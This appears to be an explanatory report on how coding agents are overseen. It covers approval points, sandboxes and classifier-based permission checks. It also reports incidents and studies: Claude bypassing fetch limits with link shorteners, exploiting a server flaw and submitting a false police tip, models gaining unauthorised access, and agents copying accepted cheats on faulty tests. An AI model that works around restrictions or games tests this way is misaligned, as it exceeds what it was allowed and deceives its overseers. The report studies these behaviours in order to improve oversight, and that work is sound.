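A common scaffold makes models easier to compare, and the maker's own scaffold shows what its customers are likely to get. A large gap between the two scores is a reason to check for a broken adapter or a poor match between model and scaffold. For a dangerous-capability test, the scaffold that scores higher is more informative, but evaluators should choose it on separate tasks so that they don't just pick the luckier result.

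Publishing the configuration takes little effort by comparison. Dan and colleagues released the exact settings for their runs and all 5,778 trajectories from their scaffold comparison. A version number alone may not identify the configuration of a product like Codex CLI, because OpenAI can change a model's prompt from its server. Saving the prompts the model received would solve that problem.

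## Human and automatic oversight at each point of the loop

People and programs can intervene in a run only at the points where the control loop allows it. The pseudocode below adds the common checks to a plain ReAct loop that starts with a plan.

```
plan = model(task)
review(plan)                  # before any change
repeat:
    reply = model(messages)
    messages = messages + reply
    for each action in reply:
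        review(action)        # before it runs
        output = run(action)
        review(output)        # before the model reads it
        messages = messages + output
    if reply means "finished":
        review(result)        # at the stop
        leave the loop
review(patch)                 # before anyone merges it
```

The reviewer can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Most agents have only some of these checks.

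Only a check before an action can prevent the action's effects. If an agent deletes rows from a live database while fixing a bug, the patch won't show the deletion, because a patch lists only changes to files. Reviewers have more information at later checks, though, because before a command runs they can read the command but not its result.

### What a reviewer sees in each kind of loop

A ReAct trajectory is fairly easy to follow because each observation comes right after its action, but many runs are long, with dozens of steps to review. Someone who approves actions one at a time also has to judge each one without knowing what it will lead to. In the profile-page example, rewriting the saving code looks reasonable until the page test fails.

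A plan is much shorter, and a reviewer sees it before any code changes, but Oota and colleagues' results show that approving it doesn't determine what the agent will do.

After a repair loop, the reviewer sees a passing test log but not how many rounds failed before it. In the earlier calculation with easy and hard tasks, 23% of the patches that pass in the first round are wrong, compared with 59% of those that pass in the fourth. Showing the number of failed rounds next to the patch would take almost no work and would indicate which patches need a closer look.

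With retry, the reviewer may see only the winning attempt. If 22 of Agentless's 40 patches agree and 18 don't, the disagreement is a reason to doubt the submitted patch, but the reviewer can't see it in the patch itself. If the selector filters out runs that broke the rules, as in the flight-delay experiment, a reviewer who reads only the winner could also conclude that the agent always follows them.

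Tree search produces more output than most people would read, and some logs, such as AgentTune's, leave out the rejected branches. The commands in those branches still ran, so if one of them sent an email, the accepted path has no record of it.

### Approvals, sandboxes and risk reviewers

Cline and Gemini CLI ask the user to approve individual tool calls, such as an edit or a shell command, though the user can choose to approve some kinds of call automatically. Reviewing a call lets the user stop it before it does harm, but the text of a command may reveal little about what it will do. For example, the effect of `python fix.py` depends on what the agent wrote into that file earlier.

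Permission rules that match the text of a command have the same weakness. A rule that checks only the first word would allow `cd src && rm -rf data` if `cd` were on the allowed list. Barbaste and colleagues found permission checks that account for the command's syntax, which can catch the deletion in the second half but not one inside a Python script.

An operating-system sandbox restricts what a command can do, however the command is written. A sandbox that forbids writes outside the project folder blocks them whether they come from `rm`, a script or a compiled program. Codex CLI has such a sandbox on three platforms, along with policy rules and a second model that scores the risk of actions that need approval. The sandbox doesn't rely on anyone's judgement, but it has no information about the task, so it can't detect that an agent is emptying the wrong table in a database the agent has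 permission to use. The second model may or may not catch that mistake.

Other controls are weaker than their names suggest. For example, Hermes's stuck detector only warns the model by default, and the run continues regardless of how the model responds.

Claude Code can run subagents without permission dialogs. Dialogs would be impractical with several subagents working in the background, but without them a rule or another model has to approve or deny every request. The user may therefore make no decisions after starting the main agent. OpenHands instead keeps actions that need confirmation pending, so a person can answer later.

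### How people use these controls

Most of the data on supervision comes from Anthropic and covers its own products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

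Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching for problems. That's plausible, but interruptions could rise even if users aren't watching more closely, because a user who has turned approvals off can object only by interrupting.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns left little to watch. But in early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Three months earlier, the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand was under 25 minutes.

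Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

In a wider sample of tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all calls seemed irreversible, but if every call carried that risk independently, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in work such as sending email, so the figure for coding could be quite different. Claude classified the calls, and some human review may not have been visible to Anthropic.

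Newer figures suggest that people pay little attention to individual permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Many users have also written rules that let the agent run any command through an interpreter such as Python without asking, which in practice allows nearly everything.

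Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may also reject a plan just because they wanted something else. Still, people seem to engage most with plans, which agents often don't follow.

### Replacing the permission prompt with a model

Anthropic addresses habitual approval with auto mode, which became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Before each tool call runs, a classifier model checks whether it is safe or risky. If the classifier blocks a call, Claude can look for another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking for manual approval. A separate check scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before Claude reads the content.

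To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that the study was measuring their approvals. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

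The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline matters for people who work with the tool all day, and Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been more careless. The comparison also doesn't include the classifier's false alarm rate. At Gusto, an auto mode customer, about 10% of sessions included a block.

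Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the tasks in each mode could explain part of the gap.

How much a check helps also depends on the model being checked. Anthropic commissioned tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts against Claude succeeded in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, so most of the resistance came from Claude itself. Codex's reviewer seems to have helped GPT-5.6 Sol a lot, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. Simon Willison, a programmer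 who worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, was cautious about Anthropic's claims.

### What the records preserve

OpenHands keeps every event in a persistent log, even after compaction, while Aider replaces older conversation with a summary. If the agent misread an early test result, the OpenHands log still contains the original output, but Aider's summary may contain only the misreading. This matters less for Aider than for most agents because its user normally watches the output arrive at the terminal, whereas someone reviewing an overnight run has only the record.

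Even a complete event log covers only what passes through the scaffold. If an agent runs a script that sends 100 web requests, the log contains only the command and whatever the script prints. A reviewer would need the script itself or a network log to find out where the requests went.

Old records can reveal problems that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs contained the fourth incident, from January, and staff came across them only in August, while preparing transcripts for METR.

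Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. People couldn't have read even the 2%, so confidence in this result depends on how well the scan and Claude's review worked.

### Mistakes that build up when nobody checks

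In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested what happens when agents work through many requests without supervision. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent received each request in a new conversation, with the code as it had left it after the previous request. Hidden tests graded its work on every request, and the agent never learned the results.

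On average, ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. In chains, they completed 66% to 84% of requests, and only 51% of chains ended with all the hidden tests passing. In 39% of chains, the agent also got every request right when it came up and never broke a passing test.

Much of this drop comes from compounding. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent requests would get all 20 right 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Giving agents the same request on two versions of the code provides better evidence that uncaught mistakes do further damage. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from a version with an uncaught mistake than when they started from the developers' own code.

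The table shows four of the models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Chains completed | Next request succeeds, no earlier failures | Next request succeeds, three or more earlier failures | Failing tests repaired, no message | Failing tests repaired, after one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 78.1 | 30.1 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 93.9 | 69.1 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
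| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 7.9 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 90.7 | 66.5 | 22.4 | 35.8 |

The message in the last column said only that verification had failed. With one such message and one repair round after each failed request, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Restarting on the same code without the message didn't help. However, the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test.

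More detailed feedback is better than more rounds of feedback. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of a message that didn't name them. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points. In the main experiment, though, hidden tests triggered the message, and a real user would miss some of the failures those tests caught.

A second model couldn't replace the user. The ten models were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished implementation was correct. The lenient ones accepted 77% to 95% of wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones. The auto mode classifier did far better because it looked for clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to detect than a wrong bug fix that can consist entirely of harmless edits.

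Most of these runs used mini-SWE-agent. Four of the models also ran in Codex CLI, OpenHands and Pi, and completed no more chains there.

### Working around a restriction

When an action is blocked in a ReAct loop, the model receives the block as another observation and chooses its next action, which may be one that nobody thought to block.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, found ways to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Most of the reported behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

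In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It reached a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up tip. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic told the police about it in October.

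Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. They are examples and don't show how often a model reacts this way. Anthropic also chose most of the settings, so developers using Claude Code on an ordinary repository might see less of this behavior, or see it in different forms.

Auto mode lets Claude look for another route after a block, which is useful when that route is safe. But looking for another route after a failure can also lead Claude to an unsafe action. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked that and referred the decision to the user.

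Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter check that the company built for its own evaluations. A classifier monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the model gets no second try. A developer probably wouldn't accept this response to every blocked command, but it makes sense for a few serious ones.

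### Cheating that spreads through shared records

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that can read one another's work. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a more controlled test, Vaid chose what the record contained, and adding a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

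An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but this helped only partly, because 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. The rejected code still contained a method that passed the test. This is a problem for any retry or outer loop that gives later agents the full record of earlier attempts. One option is to keep the full record for human reviewers and remove rejected cheats from the version that agents read, though Vaid didn't test this.

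Handing the work to a new agent limited how much cheating carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Warnings from honest agents worked well, but mainly before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the same cheat was labelled as accepted.

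Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents in which each saw its neighbours' code. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, which is presumably less common in real projects. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

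### How far rules in code can go

The main argument for putting oversight in code is that the rule applies whatever the model intends. If the scaffold gives a test agent read-only web access, the agent can't submit a police tip, whether it is confused, careless or deliberately deceptive. An instruction in the prompt can't guarantee that. Read-only access also blocks every form, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate police forms in particular.

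The main objection is that a capable model with a shell can do many things the designer didn't foresee. It can often write and run a program that substitutes for a tool it lacks. Claude's link-shortening shows how a limit can work as written and still fail at its purpose.

Rules about effects are harder to get around than rules about commands, but they also block more legitimate work. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the October findings, which prevents this kind of incident but also any test that needs the live web. A developer's agent without network access can't download a missing package. Users may turn off a restriction that gets in the way too often, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks bypassed.

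Rules also work only if they are configured correctly. The models in Anthropic's four security incidents were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

Permission rules would not have prevented most of the failures in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, because the agent's job is to edit the project's code. In the profile-page example, rewriting the code that saves changes would pass every approval and stay inside any sandbox. Someone would find the mistake in a few seconds by changing a display name and reloading the page, preferably before giving the agent its next request.
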